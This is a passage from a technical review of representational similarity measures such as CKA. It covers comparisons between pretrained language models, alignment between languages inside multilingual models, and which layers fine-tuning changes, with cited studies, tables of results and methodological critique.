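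Trained and untrained models mostly had low similarity, but the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of untrained ones. This resemblance alone could make the bottom layers of two trained models look alike. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices, so if two layers each score 0.9 with the same untrained layer, each is about 26 degrees from it. The two layers are then at most 52 degrees apart, so their CKA is at least 0.62.

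The shared input is a likely cause. An untrained model still gives every occurrence of "the" the same starting vector. If its layers mostly preserve that vector, they will place those occurrences close together, as will the bottom layer of a trained model. Wu and colleagues attributed the agreement of lower layers to their closeness to the input. Deconfounded CKA later addressed this influence of the input.

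A recent experiment supports this explanation. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, including both BERT models and both GPT-2 models from the 2020 study. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks the distances between sentences in each model and correlates the rankings. One model read intact sentences while the other read either the same sentences with the words in random order or paraphrases of them. In the first layer, scrambling the words lowered agreement only slightly, and less than paraphrasing did. Near the output, scrambling cut the score from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing cut it only to 0.44. The similarity between the models' first layers therefore comes mostly from which words are present.

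The shift between BERT and XLNet holds up better than the other findings because lower layers in one model match higher layers in the other. Shared input words or a similar position in the network would tend to make lower layers match lower layers.

### Do higher layers really diverge?

The lower scores of higher layers could partly reflect a few neurons with very large activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how such neurons affect the cosine similarity between words in GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and a related model. After they removed one neuron, the similarities computed from the remaining neurons explained only 2.8% of the variation in the original similarities in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in BERT's second-to-last layer. Removing three neurons from GPT-2's last layer lowered the share explained to 23%. Removing neurons from the input layers of these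 three models had almost no effect. The dominant neurons often respond to a period or to the first position in the text, and removing them from GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions.

Timkey and van Schijndel didn't test CKA, but CKA also gives most weight to directions with high variance. Centering does not solve the problem, because these neurons still dominated in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet after the researchers subtracted the mean. The size of the effect also varies widely between models. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports an average variance of about 3,512 for GPT-2's largest such neuron, against 4.87 for BERT's. A low CKA between the two models' higher layers could therefore mainly reflect a few extreme neurons that GPT-2 has and BERT lacks. The effect may be very large in newer models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of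 Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports a CKA of about 0.81 between the untrained models but only about 0.01 between the trained ones, and attributes this reversal to such neurons.

Some evidence suggests that the models do diverge. Ethayarajh found that words in the same sentence become more alike in ELMo's higher layers and less alike in BERT's, while in GPT-2 they are no more alike than random words. But these results rely on cosine similarity, and they changed a great deal when Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the neurons that dominate that measure.

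### Later comparisons with other measures

No later study appears to have compared all ten models again using a different index. The closest is by Wu and Khosla. On a broad sample of sentences, agreement between models fell with depth under RSA, but rose through the middle layers when measured by Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other, or by how well a linear map predicted one model's activations from the other's. The curves average over all pairs of models, including newer and larger ones, so they don't show what happens among the older models alone. They still make it risky to treat the decline with depth as a general fact about language models.

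*Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (Antonello, Vo and colleagues, 2021), which overlaps with the 2020 set, raises a similar doubt. The study measured how well compressed versions of 100 representations predicted one another. The layers of GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and a third next-word model followed similar paths, from fixed word vectors toward the vector of the next word. BERT and a related model started closer to the middle of this path and ended in a similar place. This supports grouping models by objective, but the groups differed most in the early layers, where CKA had found the most agreement. Antonello and colleagues warn that this difference may have arisen because they extracted the representations differently for the BERT-type models.

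A difference between model families can also disappear when the similarity index changes. With CKA, it is easier to match captions to their images when BERT represents the captions than when GPT-2 does, which makes BERT look closer to vision models. *ContraSim* (2023) introduces a similarity measure that is trained on examples, and with this measure the two language models do about equally well.

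All ten models in the 2020 study date from 2018 or 2019, have at most 24 layers and are very small by current standards, so even a firm result about them would need to be tested again on today's large language models.

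## Comparing languages inside multilingual models, 2019 to 2026

The comparisons so far ran the same text through different networks, but a multilingual language model lets researchers compare languages within one network. Much of the early work concerns multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer model trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. After fine-tuning on a task in English, such as recognizing names, mBERT can do the same task in Russian or Hindi, even though nobody gave it translations to learn from. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. A popular explanation, for which CKA supplied much of the evidence, is that the lower layers convert every language into a shared form, the middle layers work in that form, and the last layers convert back to the individual language to predict its words.

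### Translations as paired inputs

To compare two languages, researchers can run 1,000 English sentences and their Russian translations through the model and record the activations of one layer. The English activations form a matrix X and the Russian activations form a matrix Y, so the fifth row of X represents the fifth English sentence and the fifth row of Y represents its translation. Computing CKA between X and Y at each layer gives a curve of scores from input to output. A high score means that sentences with similar activations in English also have similar activations in Russian.

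English and Russian can have a CKA score of 1 even if a sentence and its translation have different activations. Centering removes any constant difference between the languages, and CKA ignores rotation, so the model could use the same neurons for different purposes in each language without lowering the score. A classifier trained on English, by contrast, gives each neuron a fixed weight, so it works on Russian only if the model uses the neurons in much the same way for both languages.

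The score also needs a baseline, because unrelated sentences don't score zero. If we pair each English sentence with a random Russian one, the squared overlap between an English component and a Russian component averages 1/(n − 1) for n sentences. If each language's variation also spreads evenly over k directions, CKA is about k/(n − 1), which is 0.15 for 150 directions and 1,001 sentences.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) measured this baseline by shuffling the order of one language's sentences. It compared nine small models, each trained on a single language. With ordinary averaging of words, the last layers scored 0.70 on real translations and 0.15 on shuffled ones, over 36 language pairs and four collections of text. Shuffling breaks every link between the two sentences, so the gap, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to meaning, also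 includes the effect of anything else translations share, such as length, numbers and names. *ContraSim* uses a related control for mBERT and another multilingual model, comparing each batch of sentences with its translation and with ten random batches.

A sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of words, so researchers usually condense each sentence into one vector, which is called pooling. The choice of method can roughly double the similarity score. On one of the four collections, Zhou and colleagues obtained 0.72 by averaging all words equally and 0.78 by giving later words more weight, which suits models whose later words can draw on more of the sentence. When they skipped pooling and matched individual words with their translations, the score was only 0.38. The shuffled baseline also fell, to 0.03, as expected if there are many more words than sentences.

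### The case for a shared space

The first large study, *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, 2019), used SVCCA to compare 103 languages in a translation model, using about 3,000 test sentences available in all of them. When the model translated into English, the source languages became more alike from layer to layer in the encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) puts these SVCCA scores at about 0.5 to 0.6. Related languages clustered, and the influence of the alphabet weakened with depth. Serbian and Croatian, which the test data wrote in different alphabets, almost coincided at the top of the encoder.

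Similarity did not fall at the end of this encoder, which does not predict words. This fits the idea that the last layers of a language model become language-specific because they have to predict words in a particular language. The decoder fits this idea less well, because its representations of different source languages became less similar even though it always produced English in this setting.

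Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) used CKA to compare languages in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*. They trained 8-layer models similar to BERT, some on English plus one other language and some on a single language, and compared averaged sentence vectors for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. Similarity between languages was only slightly higher within bilingual models than between separately trained ones, and the difference shrank for more distant languages. Similarity was lowest when the model on the non-English side was untrained. It was highest in the first few layers, although later papers cite this study alongside ones that found a peak in the middle layers.

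The separate models have high CKA scores even though their neurons don't correspond. The French model has never processed English, and a classifier trained on the English model would be useless on it without a mapping between the two sets of neurons. Wu, Conneau and colleagues found that transfer between languages depends on shared weights. Their English–Russian model scored 68.7% on Russian in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When each language had its own word vectors and its own lower six layers, accuracy fell to 35.8%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Removing all shared vocabulary lowered scores by only about one point, averaged over three languages.

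Zhou and colleagues showed this more directly. They searched for each sentence's translation by finding the closest vector in the other language's model. The best rotation of one model onto the other raised the success rate from 0.2% to 88.7%, while CKA stayed at 0.713.

The similarity is real, though, and a rotation makes it possible to use one model's activations in another. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activations for a country name, rotated them, and inserted them into another language's model while it was completing a sentence about a different country's capital. This raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 66–85% of cases, depending on the language. Random activations did so about half the time, and activations from the same model did so 76–98% of the time.

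### First align, then predict

*First Align, then Predict* (Muller, Elazar and colleagues, 2021) is the main source for the view that languages share representations in the middle layers of multilingual models. The paper used 1,000 translated sentences and ordinary averaging to compute CKA between English and Russian in versions of mBERT fine-tuned for three tasks. CKA rose steadily to about 0.78 at layer 5 and then declined. The pretrained model and the other languages tested followed the same curve.

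Muller and colleagues also tested the layers without CKA, by resetting pairs of layers to random weights before fine-tuning on English. Resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered grammatical parsing accuracy by about one point in English and by almost 16 points on average in other languages. Resetting the top two layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 points in English and raised it by 1.0 point in the other languages. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages and the upper layers perform the task independently of the language.

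The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Fine-tuning on English can repair the reset layers for English words but doesn't train them on Russian ones, so performance would drop most in other languages even if the lower layers held only separate knowledge of each language. Muller and colleagues did rule out a general weakness on unfamiliar text, since performance dropped no more on English literature than on ordinary English.

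Their curve contradicted *BERT is not an Interlingua* (2019), in which Singh and colleagues had argued that mBERT's languages move apart with depth. Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, traced the conflict to Singh and colleagues' use of the CLS token, an extra position at the start of the text, as the sentence vector and PWCCA as the similarity index. When Del and Fishel repeated the comparison for English and five other European languages, similarity fell with depth only if they used both the CLS token and PWCCA. Changing either one reversed the trend.

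The CLS token explains a good part of this. It enters mBERT as the same vector for every sentence and is trained to summarize the text only at the last layer, so in the early layers it contains little information about the sentence. When Del and Fishel used CLS vectors to look for translations among 10,000 sentences, they found almost none in layers 0 to 4. High similarity between these early vectors therefore doesn't show that the model treats translations alike.

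Del and Fishel then compared 378 pairs of languages by applying CKA to averaged word representations. In XLM-R, a stronger multilingual model of the same depth, similarity was highest at layer 7. Most languages formed one group at that layer, with related languages closer together within it.

### Del and Fishel's case against CKA

In *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, Del and Fishel (2022) rejected the index they had recommended a year earlier. They trained three versions of XLM-R on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differed only in where they normalized activations (rescaled them to a standard range). All three transferred about equally well. After fine-tuning on English, they scored 79–81% on English sentence pairs, 72% on French and 70–72% on Bulgarian.

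CKA was fairly high at every layer in two of the three versions. In the third, which used the Normformer scheme, it rose over the first layers, dropped sharply in the middle and stayed near zero from layer 6 to layer 12. A second training run with a different seed gave the same result. Yet in those layers, the closest match to an English sentence among 10,000 French sentences was its correct translation more than half the time.

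SVCCA and PWCCA gave about 0.5 to 0.8 for the same layers, so the cause is probably how CKA weights or normalizes components. Perhaps one large component in the Normformer model varies differently in each language and outweighs the rest, as with networks A and C in the earlier example of dogs and cars. Del and Fishel did not identify the neurons responsible, and they consider this difficulty another objection to CKA.

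Their deeper objection is that CKA answers the wrong question. Ignoring rotation is useful for comparing two networks, whose neurons have no common order. Within one network the neurons are the same for both languages, and a classifier relies on that. They therefore proposed average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), which compares each neuron with itself:

**ANC(X, Y) = (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(xⱼ, yⱼ)|**

Here d is the number of neurons, and xⱼ and yⱼ are the activations of neuron j for the English sentences and their translations. If two uncorrelated neurons in a two-neuron layer swapped roles between English and French, CKA would still be 1 but ANC would be 0. ANC also weights every neuron equally, however little its activation varies.

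ANC rose and then fell across the layers of the Normformer model, as well as in mBERT and XLM-R, where it peaked at about 0.7. Del and Fishel then found the same pattern in XLM-R models with up to 10.7 billion parameters and in XGLM models with 564 million to 7.5 billion. XGLM is a family of multilingual models that predict the next word. They take this as evidence that the pattern holds across model sizes and training objectives.

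Two things weaken the case for ANC. Del and Fishel accepted it partly because it reproduced the expected curve for mBERT and XLM-R, which earlier studies had established largely with CKA. The absolute value in the formula also conflicts with their argument about classifiers. If a neuron rises for an English sentence and falls for its French translation, the correlation is negative but still counts as agreement under ANC, even though a classifier with fixed weights would get the French sentence wrong. The Normformer result doesn't depend on ANC, however, because the successful transfer and matching are enough to show that a CKA near zero can be badly misleading.

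### The middle layers of newer models

Most current language models are decoders, which predict the next word from the words before it. Several studies find that similarity between languages peaks in the middle layers of these models, though few use ordinary CKA. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) uses a variant called SoftCKA, which compares the individual tokens of one language directly with those of another. In models with conventional attention throughout, the SoftCKA score rises smoothly toward the middle layers and declines in the final ones. Because the comparison is direct, a high score requires the two languages' activations to lie close together, which ordinary CKA does not require.

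*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) reports that similarity between languages increases up to the middle of a larger decoder and is more stable across the layers of a small one. In most of its encoders, the type of model mBERT is, similarity falls until the middle, the opposite of what Muller and colleagues found. Across layers, similarity didn't follow the same pattern as the consistency of the models' answers in different languages. The paper suggests that similar representations may be necessary for consistent answers but are not sufficient.

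In the separately trained decoders of Zhou and colleagues, CKA between English and French barely changed with depth under all three ways of forming the rows. But the search for translations after rotation worked best in layers 6 to 8 of 12, so whether the middle layers stand out depends on the test, even for the same models.

The evidence is clearer that the last layers are specific to the output language. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares copies of a model, each fine-tuned to translate English into a different Indian language. At layer 36, the last one, CKA between copies was often above 0.95 for the source text and in some cases below 0.20 for the translations. The source text was English for every copy, so the high values are only weak evidence of similarity between languages. The low values come from text in different languages, at the point where each copy predicts its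 next word.

The middle layers still encode which language a word belongs to. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify a word's language from its activations in 21 decoders. Accuracy was at least 96% at every layer of every model. In the middle layers of the more strongly multilingual models, the few largest directions carried no information about the language, and the classifiers relied on smaller ones. Calling these layers "shared" can therefore mean at most that the languages have their largest directions in common. CKA would miss much of the remaining difference, because centering each language separately removes any constant marker of that language.

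Some researchers already use the peak to decide where to intervene. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) represents each chemistry question by the activation at its last token and averages CKA over language pairs. It treats the layer with the highest average as a candidate for removing knowledge in all languages at once. This assumes that scores at different depths are comparable, which the Normformer case gives reason to doubt.

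### Does CKA predict transfer?

Within mBERT, languages with more similar representations seemed to transfer better. Muller and colleagues averaged CKA over all layers for each of 17 languages and correlated it with the gap between performance in the source language and in the others. The rank correlations were about 0.75 for parsing and part-of-speech tagging, and 0.47 for named entity recognition. They inferred that better alignment leads to better transfer. But languages close to English in grammar and vocabulary would probably have similar representations and transfer well even if alignment didn't cause transfer. Zhou and colleagues found that even between separate models, CKA falls as the grammars become more different (the rank correlation is −0.64).

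Holmström and colleagues asked instead whether CKA identifies the models that transfer best. They fine-tuned 21 models from five families on five English tasks, tested them in up to nine other languages, and averaged the results into a transfer score. They compared CKA and ANC with interlingual local overlap (ILO), which is high when many tokens have several other languages among their five nearest neighbors. The table shows six of the models.

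| Model | CKA | ANC | ILO | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B (mostly English) | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

CKA is higher for BLOOM-560M than for Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B transfers far better. Over all 21 models, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.14 for CKA, 0.84 for ANC and 0.90 for ILO. The CKA and ANC figures are averages over layers, while the ILO figure uses its peak. Using the same rule for all three didn't change their ranking. ANC mostly separated model families. Only ILO also predicted, beyond chance, which models within a family would transfer better.

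Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's failure to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in nearly the same direction, which they think inflates the score. That can't be the whole explanation, because their version of CKA includes centering, so a constant shared direction can't affect it any more than it affects ANC. A few very large components are a more plausible cause, because centering doesn't remove them. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, two directions were enough to cover 98% of the variation between tokens at the layer the researchers measured.

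Holmström and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors ILO, because both ILO and transfer depend on the languages mixing locally. Five families are also a small sample. Still, a correlation of 0.14 across models whose transfer scores range from about 0.3 to almost 0.7 is strong evidence against using average CKA to choose a multilingual model.

### Languages with little training text

All ten languages in that comparison are well represented in training data. In studies that include other languages, some are outliers. In the 378 comparisons by Del and Fishel, Hindi, Urdu, Swahili and Thai were far from the main group in XLM-R's layer 7. Scarce text alone doesn't explain why, because Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian were in the main group. Del and Fishel did not identify a cause.

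Training a separate model for each language helps separate the effect of the language from the effect of the amount of text. Zhou and colleagues compared their English model with models of four low-resource languages, each trained on roughly as much text as the English one. At the middle layer, CKA was 0.84 for Tagalog, 0.82 for Swahili, 0.80 for Uzbek and 0.81 for Amharic. French and Chinese scored 0.86 and 0.82 at the last layer. Swahili, an outlier in XLM-R, was not one here. The shuffled control matters most for Amharic, whose baseline was 0.41, compared with about 0.25 for the others. Scores also rose as the training text for each language grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, although some of the models trained on more text were also larger.

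Low similarity for such languages in a multilingual model may therefore reflect how little of their text it was trained on. If so, pushing their representations toward those of other languages should help. *TRepLiNa* (2025) does this in Aya-23 8B, a multilingual decoder, by adding CKA between sentences and their translations to the training objective at a single layer. Translation of low-resource languages improved most when that layer was roughly between the 10th and 15th. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) aligns the middle layers with a different objective and varies the languages it aligns with English. The low-resource group gained the most, 3.8 points of F1, which combines precision and recall.

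## Which layers fine-tuning changes, 2020 to 2026

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a narrower task, usually with a new output layer. To see where the model changes, researchers run the same inputs through it before and after fine-tuning and compute CKA between the two versions of each layer. The fine-tuned model starts from the pretrained weights, so there is little doubt about which layers to compare. The results of interest are how high the scores are and how they change with depth.

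In most studies, CKA scores fall toward the output, and many papers conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers. This doesn't show that the model learns the task in those layers, because CKA measures only the amount of change. Large changes can be unnecessary for the task, which can also depend on layers that hardly change. To find out which layers a task depends on, researchers have to freeze layers, remove them or restore their old weights, and then measure accuracy.

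### BERT and XLNet

In the same study that compared ten pretrained language models, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). In the CKA heatmaps, the fine-tuned models' bottom layers closely resemble their pretrained versions, but the top layers do not. Attention weights follow the same pattern.

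The two models differed in how task-specific the changes were. After fine-tuning on any one task, XLNet's top layers were unlike every layer of the XLNet models fine-tuned on the other tasks. In BERT, fine-tuning on SST-2 affected the top layers more than fine-tuning on the other three tasks did. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because SST-2 uses single sentences, while the other tasks use sentence pairs.

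Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that how many layers change depends on the task. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on MNLI, on SQuAD (finding answers to questions in a passage) and on dependency parsing (identifying grammatical relations between words). On Wikipedia sentences, the MNLI model still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model resembled the original up to layer 7, then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5, so parsing changed more than half of the network.

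Merchant and colleagues obtained these results with representational similarity analysis, although later papers, including *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026), cite them as evidence from CKA. They took 5,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity of every pair in each model, and correlated the two lists of similarities. Cosine similarity ignores the length of each token's vector, which CKA takes into account, and the correlation subtracts one overall average from the similarities, whereas CKA centers each neuron. A score of 0.84 on this index is therefore not equivalent to a CKA of 0.84. The study still supports the claim about top layers, arguably better than another CKA study would, because a different index gave the same trend. However, Timkey and van Schijndel later showed that a few neurons can dominate cosine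 similarity in BERT's upper layers, which is a weakness of the study's method.

The choice of inputs also affects the result. When Merchant and colleagues gave the MNLI and SQuAD models examples from their own tasks instead of Wikipedia sentences, the top layers differed much more from the original model's. Wu and colleagues used newspaper sentences, so their heatmaps probably understate how much fine-tuning changed the processing of the tasks' own inputs.

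A model can retain most of its linguistic information after fine-tuning even when its similarity score is low. Merchant and colleagues trained small classifiers to read eight kinds of linguistic information from BERT, such as parts of speech and the types of named entities. After fine-tuning, the classifiers' F1 scores fell by at most about 3 points, and most fell by less than 1.5. Scores for an untrained BERT were 6 to 41 points lower than for the pretrained model.

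### Two clusters of layers

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, extended the comparison to three relatives of BERT (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) and to twelve tasks. They used each task's validation examples as inputs and compared only the representations of the CLS token, which the output layer uses to give its answer.

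In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the layers of the fine-tuned model formed two clusters on nearly every task, and layers were very similar only to others in their own cluster. For ALBERT fine-tuned on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, about the first 10 layers formed one cluster and the remaining 14 formed the other. The early cluster resembled the pretrained model, but the later one resembled none of the pretrained model's layers, so fine-tuning had not simply moved an existing representation to a different depth. A second run with a different seed produced similar later layers, which means much of the change was reproducible.

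ELECTRA's later layers, by contrast, were mostly unlike one another, even close to the output, and only a few tasks produced a faint version of the two clusters. Phang and colleagues suspect this is because ELECTRA was pretrained to detect replaced words, while the other two models were pretrained to predict hidden ones.

Using the CLS token probably makes the break between the clusters look sharper than it would for ordinary words. RoBERTa's pretraining doesn't train this token to summarize the text, and fine-tuning then makes it the only input to the output layer, so its representation has to change a great deal somewhere in the network. In a task with two possible answers, the representation may also vary mainly along one direction. Successive layers that share this direction will have a high CKA even if they differ in smaller components.

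### Image models

Fine-tuning can change an image classifier much more, and at every depth. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) started with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with residual connections, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned it to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays and computed CKA after the first convolution and after each of its four stages. They also trained networks from random weights on the X-rays.

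| Networks compared | First convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and pretrained | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned copies | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Two trained from random weights | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The scores between the fine-tuned and pretrained networks fall steadily with depth, but they are already well below 1 at the first convolution. In the last stage, the two fine-tuned copies also have little in common with each other. Much of the change there must be specific to each run, because a change needed for the X-rays would have appeared in both.

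The scores in the table are safer to compare with each other than with scores from other studies. Two networks trained on the same X-rays have a CKA of almost 0 at the first convolution, whereas Kornblith and colleagues had found similar early layers even in networks trained on different datasets. Neyshabur and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

The trend disappeared for one dataset, clipart, where the last stage was the most similar to the pretrained network after fine-tuning, at 0.50. This is likely because clipart shows the same sorts of everyday objects as ImageNet in different colors and textures, so the network could keep its late representations of objects but had to adjust the earlier processing that produces them.

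Vision transformers pretrained on a huge collection of photographs change little when fine-tuned on ImageNet or CIFAR-100, whose images are similar, and more when fine-tuned on satellite or retinal images. The first four or five layers stay well preserved in all these cases. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022), another CKA study, concludes that early layers do not change, which is too strong given the results on X-rays.

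The fine-tuning method affects the top layers most. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, studied fine-tuning on a handful of labelled images per class. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank correction. Layer 0 stayed similar to its pretrained version under both methods, but in layers 9 to 11 full fine-tuning lowered CKA with the pretrained version more than LoRA did. Full fine-tuning did not overfit, even though it changed these layers more and had so few images to train on, and more elaborate methods had little or no practical advantage over it.

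### How change accumulates with depth

CKA scores that fall from the lower to the upper layers don't show that the upper layers' weights changed most, because each layer receives the output of the layers below. If fine-tuning altered only layer 3, the scores of layers 4 to 12 would usually fall too, even though their weights hadn't changed.

Suppose that a layer's input is h in the pretrained model and h + d in the fine-tuned one, and that the layer computes the function f before fine-tuning and g afterwards. The change in its output is

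**g(h + d) − f(h) = [f(h + d) − f(h)] + [g(h + d) − f(h + d)]**

The left bracket is the change that the layer passes on from earlier layers, which would occur even if the layer's own weights had stayed fixed. The right bracket is the change that the layer's new weights add. CKA depends on the total and cannot separate them. Residual connections make the change from earlier layers especially persistent because they copy the altered input directly to the output.

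Even when fine-tuning changes every layer by the same amount, CKA with the pretrained network can fall with depth, making the top layers look most affected. Suppose a 12-layer network has one neuron per layer, and the pretrained pattern of activations passes upward unchanged. Fine-tuning then makes each layer add a new pattern that is one-fifth as large as the original and uncorrelated with everything else. At layer k, CKA with the pretrained network is 1/(1 + 0.04k), which is 0.96 at layer 1, 0.81 at layer 6 and 0.68 at layer 12.

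ALBERT, for example, shares one set of weights across all its layers to save memory, so fine-tuning changes every layer's weights identically. Phang and colleagues still found that its early layers stayed close to the pretrained model while its later layers became unlike any part of it. This difference cannot come from where the weights changed, so either the effects of the change accumulated from layer to layer, or the same change had more effect on the kind of activations that reach later layers.

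Scores don't have to fall as differences accumulate through the layers, because later layers can also discard differences that arose in earlier ones. If scores rise again toward the output, the upper layers must have partly removed changes from the lower layers. This may have happened with clipart, where the last stage had the highest score.

Fine-tuning may also change the top layers' weights more. Merchant and colleagues point out that gradients can shrink on their way back from the output, which would leave the lowest layers with the smallest updates. Neyshabur and colleagues measured the distance between the weights of separately trained copies and found that it grew toward the output. Changes in lower layers don't automatically alter the weights above them, so this evidence avoids the problem of accumulation. But the later stages of a ResNet-50 contain many more weights, which would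 increase the distance even if every weight changed by the same amount.

### Which layers the task needs

Freezing keeps chosen layers at their pretrained weights during fine-tuning. If accuracy holds up with the bottom layers frozen, changing the top layers is enough for the task. Freezing the top layers while the bottom ones adapt tests whether the task requires those changes. Wu and colleagues ran both tests and measured the following accuracies (percent correct).

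| Model and frozen layers | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 92.4 | 84.1 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| BERT, bottom six | 93.0 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| BERT, top six | 92.0 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| XLNet, none | 93.9 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| XLNet, bottom six | 93.9 | 85.6 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| XLNet, top six | 93.1 | 84.8 | 87.9 | 90.8 |

Freezing the bottom six of the twelve layers barely reduced performance on most tasks, and it saves more than half of the computation for backpropagation. Wu and colleagues present this as a practical use of their CKA results. More surprisingly, freezing the top six layers instead lowered accuracy by only about 1 point on average and 2.5 points at most. The layers that change most in ordinary fine-tuning therefore hardly need to change, because the lower layers and the output layer can adapt instead.

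Merchant and colleagues froze BERT's layers from the bottom up. Accuracy on MNLI held until freezing reached the last two layers, while performance on SQuAD dropped once three or fewer layers could change. Parsing performance dropped with far fewer layers frozen. This order matches the depth at which each fine-tuned model had diverged from the original, so the similarity scores gave some indication of how many layers each task could use. They also fine-tuned shortened versions of BERT. A six-layer version came close to the full model's performance on MNLI and SQuAD, but parsing needed more layers.

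Phang and colleagues removed the top layers of a fine-tuned model and connected the output layer to the last remaining layer. If the later layers share one representation, the model should work about as well without most of them. For RoBERTa fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, removing the top four layers lowered accuracy only from 96.1% to 95.5%, with no further training. This is a stricter test than CKA because the output layer's weights are fixed, so a rotation of the activations, which does not affect CKA, could lower accuracy.

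ALBERT could lose an even larger share of its layers. ELECTRA, which lacked the two clusters, performed extremely poorly after losing almost any number of layers. In this case, then, CKA correctly indicated which models could do without their top layers. Three models are a small sample, but the results could have contradicted the prediction.

The truncation results also show that a layer can change a lot during fine-tuning without being important to the task. RoBERTa's top four layers differ greatly from their pretrained versions, yet the model can classify reviews without them. They differ because they pass on a representation that the layers below have already formed. The middle layers do matter, because when Phang and colleagues trained a new output layer on the original model's middle layers, without fine-tuning the rest, it performed much worse than one trained on the fine-tuned model's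 middle layers.

Skipping the first layer of the fine-tuned RoBERTa badly damaged performance on several tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, while skipping any other single layer often made little difference. The first layer is among those that fine-tuning changes least, but the tasks still depend on it because all the layers above were trained to work with its output.

The pattern is similar in larger and more recent language models. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured each layer's geometry directly and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, for all models and tasks. They also applied the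 model's output layer to every layer's activations to see how early the correct answer became readable, and found that fine-tuning improved the results mainly in later layers.

Li and colleagues measured the importance of connections between model components with edge attribution patching. This method estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would weaken if the signal through a connection came from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotional words masked. The 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of performance, and they were concentrated in a few layers. These were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most, and the amount of change was only weakly related to importance overall.

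This is good evidence against inferring a component's importance from how much it changed, but it measures something slightly different from the freezing tests. Attribution scores show which components the fine-tuned model uses, including any that pretraining had already made suitable for the task, but not which fine-tuning changes improved performance. A component that already suited the task would score high on importance even if it changed little.

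### Forgetting an earlier task

When a network learns a second task, its accuracy on the first often collapses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) linked this loss to changes in the higher layers. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. CKA between a network's representations before and after the second task stayed high in the lower layers and dropped in the higher ones. The same happened when the class names stayed the same but the images changed, for instance from bicycles to motorcycles in a vehicle class.

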